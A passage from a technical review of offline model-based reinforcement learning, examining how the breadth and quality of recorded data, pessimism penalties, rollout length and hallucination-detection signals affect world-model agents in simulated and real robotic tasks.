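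The offline Dreamer agent did best with random and mixed data, while behavioural cloning did best with expert data. DrQ+BC was strong on data between these extremes. All three methods are cautious in some sense, including behavioural cloning, because imitation is an extreme way of staying close to the data.

Adding expert data to medium data did not help the Dreamer agent on the cheetah task. The medium-expert set joins recordings of two fixed policies, so it may contain two narrow ranges of behaviour with little in between. Using five times as many medium recordings raised the walker's score from 34.1 to 61.3 and the cheetah's from 17.2 to 39.2, whereas a larger expert dataset had barely helped.

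Cautious world-model agents do much better on D4RL's narrow data than on V-D4RL's, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell why. V-D4RL's datasets are smaller, its agents have to learn from images, and the two benchmarks tested different algorithms.

### Is a penalty necessary?

Uehara and Sun also analysed an alternative algorithm that draws models at random from those that remain plausible and improves the policy in each. It needs no penalty, but its guarantee holds on average over possible worlds, not in the worst case. Ni and colleagues developed this Bayesian idea into a practical agent.

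In an example with two slot machines, the data contains only plays of machine A, which pays out half the time. The models in an ensemble therefore make similar predictions about A and different ones about B. With a large enough penalty for this disagreement, the agent plays A for all 100 rounds, however good B is. An agent that instead maximizes its average return over the ensemble learns to try B briefly and then stay with the better machine. Compared with always playing A, it earns slightly less if B is worse but clearly more if B is better.

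NEUBAY applies this to robots with an ensemble of 100 models. Each imagined rollout uses one of them, and the policy has a memory, so it can learn to infer from recent events which kind of world it is in. A rollout stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset, which often takes between 64 and 512 steps, or when the episode ends. Stopping rollouts this way is still a form of caution, but NEUBAY does not lower the reward for uncertain actions.

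The results depend on coverage. Ni and colleagues sorted 33 datasets by the quality of the behaviour and the breadth of the data:

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

A small penalty barely changed NEUBAY's D4RL average for the three robots (80.4, compared with 80.1 without it), while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On the hopper's medium data, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Pessimism seems most useful with competent but narrow data, though NEUBAY with penalties did not match the best methods on every such dataset. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, penalties made NEUBAY perform much worse.

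All these comparisons share a weakness. Ni and colleagues chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by testing the finished policies in the real environment, which they note is also common practice for the competing methods. Someone who could not safely test a robot would have to choose the settings without those results, and would probably get lower scores.

Another recent approach continues to adapt the policy after offline training. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* describes an agent that, before each action, simulates rollouts from its current state and adjusts the policy's parameters to improve them. The paper reports consistent gains over strong baselines on 24 D4RL datasets. The agent can therefore adjust its behaviour in an unexpected state, but it does so using a world model trained on the same recordings as the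 original policy.

### Short rollouts and the edge-of-reach problem

NEUBAY's long rollouts matter because of the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues identified. Short rollouts can reach some states only at their last step, and training never corrects the estimated values of those states.

For example, suppose a corridor has 100 squares, the agent moves at most one square per step, and the recordings cover only squares 1 to 10. Starting from these squares, a five-step rollout can reach square 15 only on its last step, so a wrong value there goes uncorrected even if the model is perfect. Recordings from all 100 squares would remove the problem because rollouts could start anywhere. Rollouts of 91 steps would also remove it because they could reach square 100 with one step left.

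Broad data and long rollouts can therefore solve the same problem. But long rollouts need a model that stays accurate far from where they start, which depends on the data or on good generalization.

Ni and colleagues' experiments support this account. In a rollout of *H* steps, the estimated value of the final state has a weight of γᴴ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that weight is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 256. When they made NEUBAY stop its rollouts at lower levels of disagreement, and therefore earlier, its average score on the three D4RL robots fell from 80.1 to 45.1 and then to 22.5, and its value estimates rose far above its actual returns.

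Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, keeps short rollouts and is cautious about values instead of predictions. It updates each of its several value estimators towards

r + γ × minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)),

where Qᵢ is the estimate of the *i*th estimator. The estimators have no training data for edge-of-reach states, so they tend to disagree there, and taking the minimum gives those states a low value. RAVL also beat earlier methods on V-D4RL with DreamerV2 as its base, which suggests that Dreamer-type agents have the problem too.

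Sims and colleagues also found that existing uncertainty penalties tended to be high where value estimators disagreed, so the penalties may have worked partly by accident.

Broader data does not reliably fix the problems caused by short rollouts. When the agents used the true dynamics, replay data helped the hopper but not the walker, perhaps because many states were still at the edge of a short rollout.

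Model error remains a separate problem. Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are highly accurate on the main offline benchmarks, so edge-of-reach effects dominate there. The AnyGoal tests showed much larger errors in models of robots handling objects, and correcting the values at the end of a rollout would not fix those errors.

### ExORL changes the data and keeps the algorithm

In the ExORL project, Yarats and colleagues used their exploratory datasets to test whether offline agents still needed cautious algorithms. They compared TD3, an ordinary model-free algorithm designed for online learning, with three algorithms designed for offline use, including TD3+BC, which adds a term for imitating the recorded actions. None of the agents used a world model.

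Plain TD3 usually did best on exploratory data. The cautious algorithms keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, which makes sense when that behaviour is good, but in exploratory data it means staying close to actions that weren't chosen for any task. Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data also helps TD3 by leaving fewer untried actions for it to overestimate the value of and giving it more pieces of behaviour to combine.

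The algorithms ranked differently on task-directed data, which recorded the whole learning history of an agent trained for one task, such as making a walker stand. TD3+BC performed best on that task, but none of the algorithms transferred well to others. Across standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 scored 106 per cent higher on average with exploratory data than with recordings of an agent learning to stand.

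Yarats and colleagues also mixed exploratory and task-directed data in different proportions, keeping the total at a million transitions. On new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained on task-directed data alone, so it substituted for a more cautious algorithm.

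A world-model agent also has to estimate the value of actions that the data lacks, so it should benefit from exploratory data in the same way. Chen and colleagues' offline DreamerV3 agents, which also had no pessimism, did much better relative to the online agent when trained on exploratory data. In both studies, exploration alone was not enough for some hard tasks. For example, ExORL's policies for the running cheetah remained well below the best possible score.

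The 25 per cent figure is less likely to carry over to world models trained with expert data. A world model has to learn the dynamics as well as the values, which may require a different amount of data. ExORL's agents also received direct measurements rather than images. Its task-directed data was a complete learning history, including early failures, so it was broader than a set of expert demonstrations. Nobody appears to have repeated the mixing experiment with a world model and true expert data.

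### Evidence from legged robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) describes tests of a pessimistic world-model agent on two real robots, a four-legged ANYmal D and a humanoid Unitree G1. The world model, RWM-U, has five prediction heads, and uncertainty is measured as the variance of their mean predictions. A version of MOPO subtracts this uncertainty from the reward during imagined rollouts of 100 steps. In one test on ANYmal recordings, the estimated uncertainty rose with the model's actual error, as the method requires.

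In simulations of these two robots and a robot arm, Li and colleagues compared four kinds of data: random behaviour, a partly trained policy, a fully trained expert, and a mixture of replay data from different stages of training. Mixed data gave the highest rewards, but those from expert data were comparable, in contrast to the failures on V-D4RL. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of mixed data to its broader coverage, and say that expert data tends to tie the policy to specific dynamics.

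Similar agents without a penalty often collided or fell in the walking tasks. They did better on the robot arm when the data had enough coverage. So good coverage may make caution less important for simple tasks.

As with the four-legged robot discussed earlier, the penalty had to be about right. A λ of 1.0 worked, but 0.5 or below was too low and 2.0 or above was too high. The range of values that worked therefore spanned at most a factor of four, which leaves little room for error if nobody can test the policy first.

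In experiments on the real ANYmal, Li and colleagues varied the proportions of simulated and real data while keeping the total at a million transitions. The simulated data was the mixed dataset, which included early failures, and the real data came from running a trained policy on the robot.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Performance on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
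| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The best offline mixture beat both the policy that collected the data, which scored 0.79, and a policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, which scored 0.88. Some real data helped, presumably because it corrected for differences between the simulator and the robot. Beyond that, replacing varied simulated data with more real data made the robot perform worse and fail more often, even though the real data was more accurate.

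Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of the real recordings, which contained few risky events such as falls. The experiment cannot prove that explanation, because the two data sources differ in realism as well as variety. But the agent had an uncertainty penalty throughout, so caution did not fully make up for the missing experience. Because real falls could damage the robot, Li and colleagues recommend collecting falls in simulation instead.

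## Does broader data help an agent cope with new layouts, tasks and dynamics?

Most of the experiments so far left the environment unchanged, so the agent mainly had to cope with the results of its own drift. A new goal, moved walls or a slippery floor can cause other problems. Broad data helps most with a new goal in a familiar environment, where the dynamics stay the same. New layouts, colours and physics are harder and usually require recordings from several versions of the environment.

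### Varying the data in a two-room world

In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built 23 datasets to test how the quality, amount and coverage of recordings affect different kinds of agent. Most of their tests use a 64-by-64-pixel world of two rooms joined by a door. The agent has 200 steps to move a dot from a random starting place to a random goal in the other room.

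The recordings show random movement, not an expert's, and "quality" here means how far a single run travels. In the good-quality data, the dot starts anywhere, picks a random direction and roughly keeps to it, and the two farthest points of a run are about 28 pixels apart on average. In the low-quality data, the dot picks a new direction at every step, and that distance is only about 10 pixels. Even the low-quality data probably covers most positions, since runs start all over both rooms.

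The world-model agent, PLDM, learns to predict a compressed description of the next image and uses MPC to find actions that bring this description close to the goal's. Sobal and colleagues compared it with five model-free methods. Four learn a policy that takes the goal as an input. The fifth, HILP, maps states into a space where distance reflects the number of steps between them, and learns to move in any direction through that space.

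With 3 million good-quality transitions, the planner did worst, succeeding 79.6 per cent of the time. It did better relative to the others when the data was poorer:

- **Quality:** As random runs replaced good ones, the planner and HILP held up best.
- **Run length:** The researchers shortened the runs from 91 steps to as few as 16, keeping the total near 3 million transitions. The longest journeys take about 90 steps, so no short run contains a full solution. The four goal-based policies failed, while the planner and HILP could still combine pieces of different runs.
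- **Size:** With only a few thousand transitions, the planner still succeeded almost half the time, more often than any model-free method.

In another dataset, no run passed through the door, although about 35 per cent of runs normally do. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Good-quality data | No runs through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6 | 34.4 |
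| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC (behavioural cloning with a goal) | 86.0 | 8.4 |

Both datasets had 3 million transitions, so the gap at the door is the most likely reason for the drop. The planner lost more than half its successes but still beat the four goal-based policies. HILP lost none of its successes, so a world model is not always the best protection against a gap in coverage. The abstract of the conference version of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* describes the planner's ability to join runs as "comparable to leading model-free methods", which is more favourable than this result suggests.

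### New goals and tasks

Sobal and colleagues also had the trained agents avoid a pursuer that always takes the shortest path, a task absent from the recordings. The planner could do this without retraining by maximizing the predicted distance to the pursuer instead of minimizing the distance to a goal. HILP can similarly reverse its direction, but the planner escaped more often and stayed farther away.

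A world model suits new tasks because the dynamics stay the same and only the objective changes. But the offline data must cover the places the agent has to visit for the new task. In Sobal and colleagues' test, the data covered both rooms.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested models trained on much narrower data. The data consisted of expert recordings of Push-T, the block-pushing task from the AnyGoal tests. As in those tests, the goal came from 25 steps later than the starting point in a recorded run, and the planner had 50 steps to reach it. These test runs came from either the expert or a random policy.

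| Model | Success on expert runs | Success on random runs |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 94% | 50.8% |
| PLDM | 78% | 50.8% |
| DINO-WM | 92% | 20.0% |

The physics and the appearance of the scene were the same in both tests, so the unfamiliar starts and goals probably caused the drop. The size of the drop is less certain, because an earlier paper on the same platform, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), reports 12 per cent instead of 20 for DINO-WM on random runs.

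Maes and colleagues did not train the same models on random recordings, so their result does not prove that broader data would have helped. Sekar and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Their cheetah learned to run backwards and flip from exploratory data but not from recordings of running forwards. However, Nam and colleagues found that new goals are hardest when they involve unfamiliar contact with objects, and in Hansen and Wang's fine-tuning tests, expert recordings were at least as useful for new tasks as exploratory ones.

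### New mazes

A new layout changes what an action does in a given place. Recordings from a single maze can fit two rules equally well: "moving up from this square fails" and "moving into a wall fails". Only the second is useful in another maze. Recordings from several mazes can distinguish the two rules, because the same square is next to a wall in some mazes and not in others.

Sobal and colleagues tested this with random mazes on a four-by-four grid, with 50 to 75 per cent of the squares open. The agent saw the maze from above and controlled a ball with momentum. The recordings came from random actions, starting at random positions. Each dataset had a million transitions, whether they came from 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes.

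The planner did best on 40 unseen mazes, and it coped even when trained on only five. The model-free methods failed, and they did worse the more squares differed between the test maze and the nearest training maze, while the planner continued to succeed. All six methods succeeded at least 97 per cent of the time on a single fixed maze, so the model-free methods could control the ball but could not transfer that skill to new mazes.

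A rough calculation suggests why five mazes might be enough. Suppose each square is open with probability 0.625, independently of the others. The chance that a given square is open in all five mazes or blocked in all five is 0.625⁵ + 0.375⁵, or about 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent of squares are open in some mazes and blocked in others, so no rule based on position alone can fit the data for them.

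The planner's design may have helped too. It used a small convolutional network, which applies the same operations everywhere in an image and so favours rules that hold at every position. But planning was slow, taking 13.4 seconds per episode in the two-room world, compared with 0.12 for one of the model-free policies. All the maze recordings came from random actions, so the experiment shows the value of several layouts but does not compare exploratory with expert data.

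### Collecting data where the model is worst

An agent that can choose which versions of an environment to record can do better than one that samples them at random. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) introduced WAKER, a method for making this choice. WAKER is not an offline method, because it collects its own data in a simulator where it can change, for example, the terrain or the number of blocks. But it does address what a broad dataset should contain.

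The method aims to limit the worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between the best possible return in an environment and the return that the agent's policy earns there. Let e(π) be the share of probability that the model assigns to wrong outcomes, averaged over the situations that policy π visits in imagination. Rigter and colleagues derive their bound in three steps:

1. For one environment and one reward function, regret is at most 2γ/(1 − γ)² × [e(π\*) + e(π̂)], where π\* is the truly best policy and π̂ is the best policy according to the model. As in Ross and Bagnell's bound, this follows from applying the simulation lemma twice.
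2. Nobody knows the future task during data collection, so π\* and π̂ are unknown. But neither can have a higher average error than the exploration policy π_expl, which deliberately seeks out the model's largest errors.
3. For every possible reward function, regret is therefore at most 4γ/(1 − γ)² × e(π_expl). The worst-case regret depends on the environment where this error is largest.

The argument assumes that the model's encoder keeps all relevant information and that the agent can find the best policy inside the model.

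For example, if the discount γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor in the bound is 360. If e(π_expl) is 0.001 on gentle slopes and 0.02 on steep ones, the regret is at most 0.36 on gentle slopes and 7.2 on steep ones. More data from gentle slopes lowers the worst case only if it also improves the model on steep ones. However, the bound is loose. The highest possible return is 10, so the bound is uninformative when the error is above 0.028.

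WAKER repeats these steps:

1. It chooses an environment at random 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it favours environments where it estimates the model's error to be high.
2. An exploration policy, usually Plan2Explore, collects a run there.
3. One DreamerV2 world model trains on the data from all the environments.
4. WAKER generates imagined rollouts for the recorded environments and uses ensemble disagreement to update its error estimates.

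Rigter and colleagues tested policies for several tasks in 100 random environments and averaged the ten worst results. The next table compares WAKER with three other ways of collecting data. The block tasks and the robot tasks use different scales.

| Task | WAKER, Plan2Explore | Random environments, Plan2Explore | Most complex environment only, Plan2Explore | Random environments, random actions |
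|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.240 | 0.000 |
| Sort blocks with a car | 0.894 | 0.665 | 0.041 | 0.337 |
| Walker, walk | 818 | 749 | 543 | 224 |
| Walker, run | 313 | 280 | 223 | 114 |
| Hopper, hop | 342 | 279 | 223 | 10 |

With Plan2Explore, this version of WAKER beat random environment sampling on 13 of 14 tasks, by large margins on the block tasks and smaller ones on the robot tasks. Its average performance was similar or better, so it did not gain in the worst environments by doing worse in the others.

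The last two columns show results for data that was broad in only one way. Training only in the most complex environment gave poor results, even though the agent explored it thoroughly. Acting at random in many environments usually gave even worse results. A robust model therefore needed both a range of environments and good exploration within each.

WAKER also did better than random sampling in some environments outside the training range. With one more block than in training, its average score was 0.530, compared with 0.329 for random sampling. On terrain steeper than any in training, the hopper scored 322, compared with 260. Both changes extend variations already present in training. On stairs, which were a new kind of terrain, WAKER gave the hopper little or no advantage over random sampling.

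### Minecraft from human recordings

The Dreamer 4 experiments in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* test new layouts on a much larger scale, because every Minecraft episode took place in a new, randomly generated world. The paper uses recordings of contractors who played with a purpose, but in many worlds and with many intermediate results. The recordings are therefore neither repeated demonstrations of one route to a diamond nor curiosity-driven exploration.

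The researchers trained the policy to imitate only the sequences in the recordings that completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a tool. They trained the world model on an even sample of all the recordings, because training it only on successes might have made its predictions too optimistic. This choice fits the earlier evidence that models trained only on successes predict success for actions that fail.

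In 1,000 one-hour episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found a diamond 0.7 per cent of the time. An agent built by adapting a large vision-language model to the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of episodes and found no diamonds. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond, so finding one even rarely requires a policy that works over a very long horizon.

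To test how the model responds to new actions, a human player tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player completed 14, compared with five in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated large structures that nobody had built. This resembles action insensitivity, because Oasis predicts what players usually build instead of the results of the player's actions.

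Another experiment tested how well knowledge of the controls carries over from one region of Minecraft to the others. The model trained on video from all three regions but received the players' actions only for the Overworld, which has forests and oceans. The researchers then measured how accurately it predicted the results of actions in the Nether, which has lava and red blocks, and the End, which has yellow blocks and black towers. On a scale where 0 is a model trained without actions and 100 is a model trained with all of them, it scored 76 on one measure of image accuracy and 80 on another.

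The model therefore learned much of what the controls do in places where it had never received an action, although it had watched video of those places. In an earlier test, a model trained without video of the Nether predicted scenes there poorly. The keys and mouse also work much the same way in all three regions, so the model was applying familiar dynamics to a different setting.

None of these tests varied the range of behaviour in the recordings, so they can't show how much that range contributed to Dreamer 4's success in new worlds.

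### New colours, shapes and sizes

A model can also fail because the scene looks different, even if the task and the physics are the same. Maes and colleagues changed one feature of Push-T at a time. They took the starts and goals from random runs, so the scores in the first row are already much lower than on expert runs. All figures are success rates in per cent.

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
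|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Pusher's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

LeWorldModel and PLDM lost most of their remaining success after almost any change, though changing the pusher's shape did not affect PLDM. DINO-WM was already failing before any change, so its success rate had less room to fall. The earlier paper listed the same DINO-WM figures beside the model's 94 per cent success rate on expert runs, which made the effect of each change look far larger than it was.

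Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel with many background colours. It did well on backgrounds close to the original white and on green ones, which match the target, but its success rate fell sharply on strong reds, blues and purples. They suggest that the model relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. *VIGOR* (2026) reports that, in the comparison agents it tested on a simulated walker, a change in background or lighting alters the encoder's representation of the scene, and imagined rollouts amplify the difference.

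Exploring more positions in front of the same white background would not fix this, because every image would still have that background. Recordings with varied backgrounds can help, but perhaps only within the range they cover. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that changing the background in a maze test reduced DINO-WM's success by 10 to 40 per cent of its normal level. With randomized backgrounds in training, an extreme background outside their range still reduced success by 22 per cent.

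Some models cope without such data. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) tested three models on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. DINO-WM, which has a pretrained encoder, and a model that represents objects separately both stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. When the background colour or camera angle changed, LeWorldModel's success rate fell close to the 48 per cent that a random policy achieves. Robustness to a new appearance therefore depends on the encoder and the task as well as on the training data.

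### New physics

Changes in size and shape also affect how objects push against each other, so the Push-T results partly involve new physics. Maes and colleagues' platform can change mass and friction directly, but their published results do not include tests of those changes.

*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (2026) describes a case in which a robot pushes a box straight towards a goal. If someone then hides a weight in the right side of the box, the same push can make the box turn, even though the scene looks the same.

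Suppose the robot can push the box at its centre, on the left or on the right, and the correct place depends on the position of a hidden weight. An agent that chooses its first push from the image alone will push in the same place whether the weight is on the left, on the right or absent, so it can be correct in only one of the three cases. Recordings of every possible push on the ordinary box would not change this, because they don't show which box the robot will meet next.

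The same argument applies to other changes in dynamics. As with the toy maze, even complete coverage of one environment can't show which rules will apply in another, unless the two share those rules. The planner in Sobal and colleagues' mazes could succeed because walls block movement in every maze and the agent can see where they are, whereas a hidden weight gives the agent no visible clue to how the dynamics have changed.

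An agent may still succeed if the change is small. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the true system was x′ = 1.2x + 0.7u, and the expert's rule u = −x halved the distance to the target at every step. If a weaker motor halves the effect of each action, the same rule multiplies the distance by 0.85 at every step. The agent has learned nothing about the new motor, but the rule still works, more slowly, because it keeps correcting errors. If the motor has a quarter of its original strength, the distance is multiplied by 1.025 at every step, so it grows and the rule fails.

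An agent trained on recordings from several kinds of physics can learn how different weights or surfaces behave, then use its first few observations to work out which kind it faces. WAKER's world model has a memory that makes this possible. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) takes a more direct approach and gives the model a short clip of interaction from the test scene. In one experiment, the clip improved the model's predictions when the weight of a sliding puck, the friction of the table and the air resistance all varied at once. In another, the model produced similar descriptions for objects with similar centres of mass, even though those centres of mass were not in its training data.

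*Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) gives the model the strength of gravity as an input, so the model does not have to identify the physics itself. This is useful only when someone can measure what has changed.

When the offline data lacks information about a change, the agent has to get it from the changed environment. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), a planner fails in a maze with altered dynamics when its model stays fixed, but succeeds again when the model adapts during the test. The method in *DreamSAC* (2026) explores to find data that is informative about physical laws, but it still relies on fine-tuning to adapt to new physical parameters.

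## How can gaps in coverage be found and filled?

Nobody can record everything an agent might encounter, so it helps to know where a world model is unreliable before collecting more data. Several signals can show this without human labels, though each misses some problems. The easiest fix is to train more evenly on the existing recordings, but this can't add experience that they lack. New recordings can fill those gaps, and a fairly small amount of the agent's own experience is often enough. Collecting that experience takes much more time and care on a real robot than in a simulator.

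### Three kinds of hallucination

Hansen and Wang call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. To study where this occurs, they built MMBench2, a dataset with 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks. These include the 200 tasks on which they pretrained their 350-million-parameter model and the ten new ones from the fine-tuning comparison. They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, according to which part of the model fails:

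- **Perceptual:** The encoder and decoder misrepresent the current image before the model predicts anything. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, they may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- **Action-ignoring:** The predicted future hardly depends on the action, which is the action insensitivity described earlier. Hansen and Wang test for it by shuffling actions between recordings. If this raises the prediction error by less than 10 per cent, they count the actions as ignored.
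- **Scene-diverging:** A long rollout arrives at something impossible, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if repeating the last real frame would have been at least as accurate.

The kind of hallucination determines which part of the model needs repair. On the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang first used recordings of random actions to fine-tune only the part that predicts the next state. The model's predictions were still 11.3 decibels less accurate than repeating the last frame. When they also fine-tuned the encoder and decoder, the predictions were 2.7 decibels more accurate than repeating the last frame. Perceptual errors were therefore the main obstacle, and better predictions of movement could not make up for them.

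An encoder and decoder trained on many more images may also help. The best ready-made pair that Hansen and Wang tested reproduced images of the new tasks with an accuracy of 36.6 decibels. Their own pair reached 17.1 decibels before fine-tuning and 38.0 afterwards.

### Predicting failure from inside the model

Hansen and Wang developed three signals that should rise when the model is about to fail. None needs labels or extra training.

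- **Round-trip error:** Decode the predicted code into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the new code is from the original. A code that does not match any scene the model can represent will change a lot.
- **Flow instability:** The model generates each code from random noise in several steps, and at every step it estimates the finished result. This signal measures how much the estimates still change during the second half of the steps.
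- **Variance between samples:** Generate several predictions from different random noise, with the same past and the same action, and measure how much they differ.

All three signals also rise when a scene has a lot of movement, even if the model predicts that movement well. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each signal by the average amount of change from one step to the next.

They tested the signals on 9,000 24-frame sequences that the model had not seen. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout accuracy, so a higher signal usually meant a worse prediction. The next table gives AUROC scores for how well the signals and some simpler measures identified two kinds of hallucination. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

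| Measure | Ignored actions | Divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip error | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance between samples | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of movement alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three signals have a clear advantage for ignored actions. For divergent scenes, the amount of movement alone did slightly better than the round-trip error, so a much simpler measure would have been almost as useful. The number of frames was barely better than guessing, further evidence that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage.

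Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a coverage problem. In their maps of four tasks, the round-trip error is highest near the edges of the recorded area, which supports this conclusion. But rare states may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as faster movement or more complicated contact. The correlation of −0.80 combines 200 tasks, so part of it may reflect differences between easy and hard tasks. Filling a gap requires finding the weak places within a single task.

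### When each signal misleads

Ensemble disagreement and reconstruction error are older warning signals, and they fail in different ways. Reconstruction error compares the decoded prediction with what the agent observes, so it is available only after that observation. Two simple cases show how the two signals differ, and include the variance between samples from a single model for comparison.

In the first case, the models have learned perfectly that a coin lands on 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the second, every model has learned the false rule from the earlier corridor that the agent always moves one square closer to the goal. When the agent moves left from square 5, it reaches square 4, but the models all predict square 6.

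| Case | Ensemble disagreement | Variance between samples | Error after the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, correct models | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Corridor, false rule | 0 | 0 | 2 squares |

In the coin example, more recordings would not help, so ensemble disagreement is the best guide to missing data because the other two signals stay high forever. In the corridor example, the ensemble members make the same mistake, and only the error measured after the event reveals it. Narrow expert data makes such shared mistakes more likely, and Lu and colleagues' ensemble assigned too little uncertainty to unfamiliar states after training on expert recordings.

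Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, used a world model's prediction errors as an alarm. A trained DreamerV3 agent predicted the next 16 steps while it acted, then compared those predictions with what happened. The error rose when they increased gravity by 50 per cent for a simulated walker, and when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. Such an alarm could trigger an emergency stop, but it can't be used to identify what has gone wrong.

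Averaging prediction errors across measurements can hide a problem that affects only some of them. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a test in which socks were put on the rear wheels of a real model car to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20 per cent. The error for its turning speed rose sharply, but the average error hardly changed because it included the other measurements. Monitoring the error for each measurement separately would have made the change easier to detect.

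The same problem occurs with images. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) found that the most suspicious fifth of image patches contained more than 80 per cent of the error late in long rollouts. Their method trains a separate network to remove artificial noise from real next states, given the current state. If that network would change a predicted state a lot, the prediction is probably wrong. On two simulated navigation tasks, this check detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.80, and the network could also correct part of the error without new data or retraining the world model.

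The MEND network checks only whether a predicted state could follow from the current one under some action, so it can miss a prediction that would be correct for a different action. A world model that ignores actions tends to make this kind of error. The network also learns from the same kind of recordings as the world model, so it may flag a valid but unrecorded state as a hallucination.

### Using the existing data more evenly

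The simplest fix is to change how often training uses each recording. In Hansen and Wang's data, every training task had the same number of episodes, but episodes lasted from 25 to 1,000 steps. If every frame is equally likely to be chosen, a task with 1,000-step episodes gets 40 times as much training as one with 25-step episodes. Hansen and Wang instead made every task equally likely to be chosen.

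They trained each of the model's two parts, the tokenizer (the encoder and decoder) and the dynamics model, for another 30,000 steps. The table shows the change from the original model when they sampled evenly across tasks to train one part or both.

| Measure | Tokenizer only | Dynamics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction (dB) | +0.46 | −0.01 | +0.44 |
| Error ratio with shuffled actions | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.29 |
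| Rollout accuracy (dB) | +0.42 | +0.68 | +0.88 |

Part of each gain may come from the extra training. Comparing the first and last columns is fairer, because both versions had the same amount of extra training and the same even sampling for the tokenizer. Sampling evenly for the dynamics model as well added 0.46 decibels of rollout accuracy, or roughly 10 per cent less squared error. It also accounted for nearly all the increase in sensitivity to actions.

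Sampling tasks evenly needs no new recordings, but it can't create coverage that the dataset lacks. On the ten new tasks, rollout accuracy was −12.44 decibels before the change in sampling and −12.52 after it. The method also leaves the balance within each task unchanged. If 99 per cent of a task's frames show the same expert route, those frames still make up 99 per cent of the training on that task.

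### Collecting data where the model is weakest

When a dataset lacks the necessary experience, the same warning signals can guide the collection of more. Hansen and Wang used the round-trip error for this, in the following procedure:

1. From the current state, a planner proposes many action sequences, each 32 steps long.
2. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence, and the round-trip error, adjusted for movement, gives it a score.
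3. The planner keeps the sequences with the highest scores, generates similar ones and scores them again.
4. The agent carries out the first 16 steps of the best sequence in the real simulator and records what happens. It then plans again from its new state.
5. After 50 episodes per task, the tokenizer and the dynamics model train on the new recordings.

This resembles the model-predictive control used for ordinary tasks, except that the planner looks for likely errors instead of rewards. Unlike Plan2Explore, it doesn't need an ensemble or a separate exploration policy. On the new tasks, its recordings led to planning scores about 90 per cent as high as those from expert or human recordings.

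One weakness is that the pretrained model appears to guide the whole collection. The agent then keeps returning to a gap it has already visited several times, because the model has not yet learned from those visits. Plan2Explore avoids this by retraining its models as it explores. A planner that searches for the highest warning signal may also find states where the signal itself is wrong, much as an ordinary planner exploits errors in predicted reward.

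### Adding the agent's own experience

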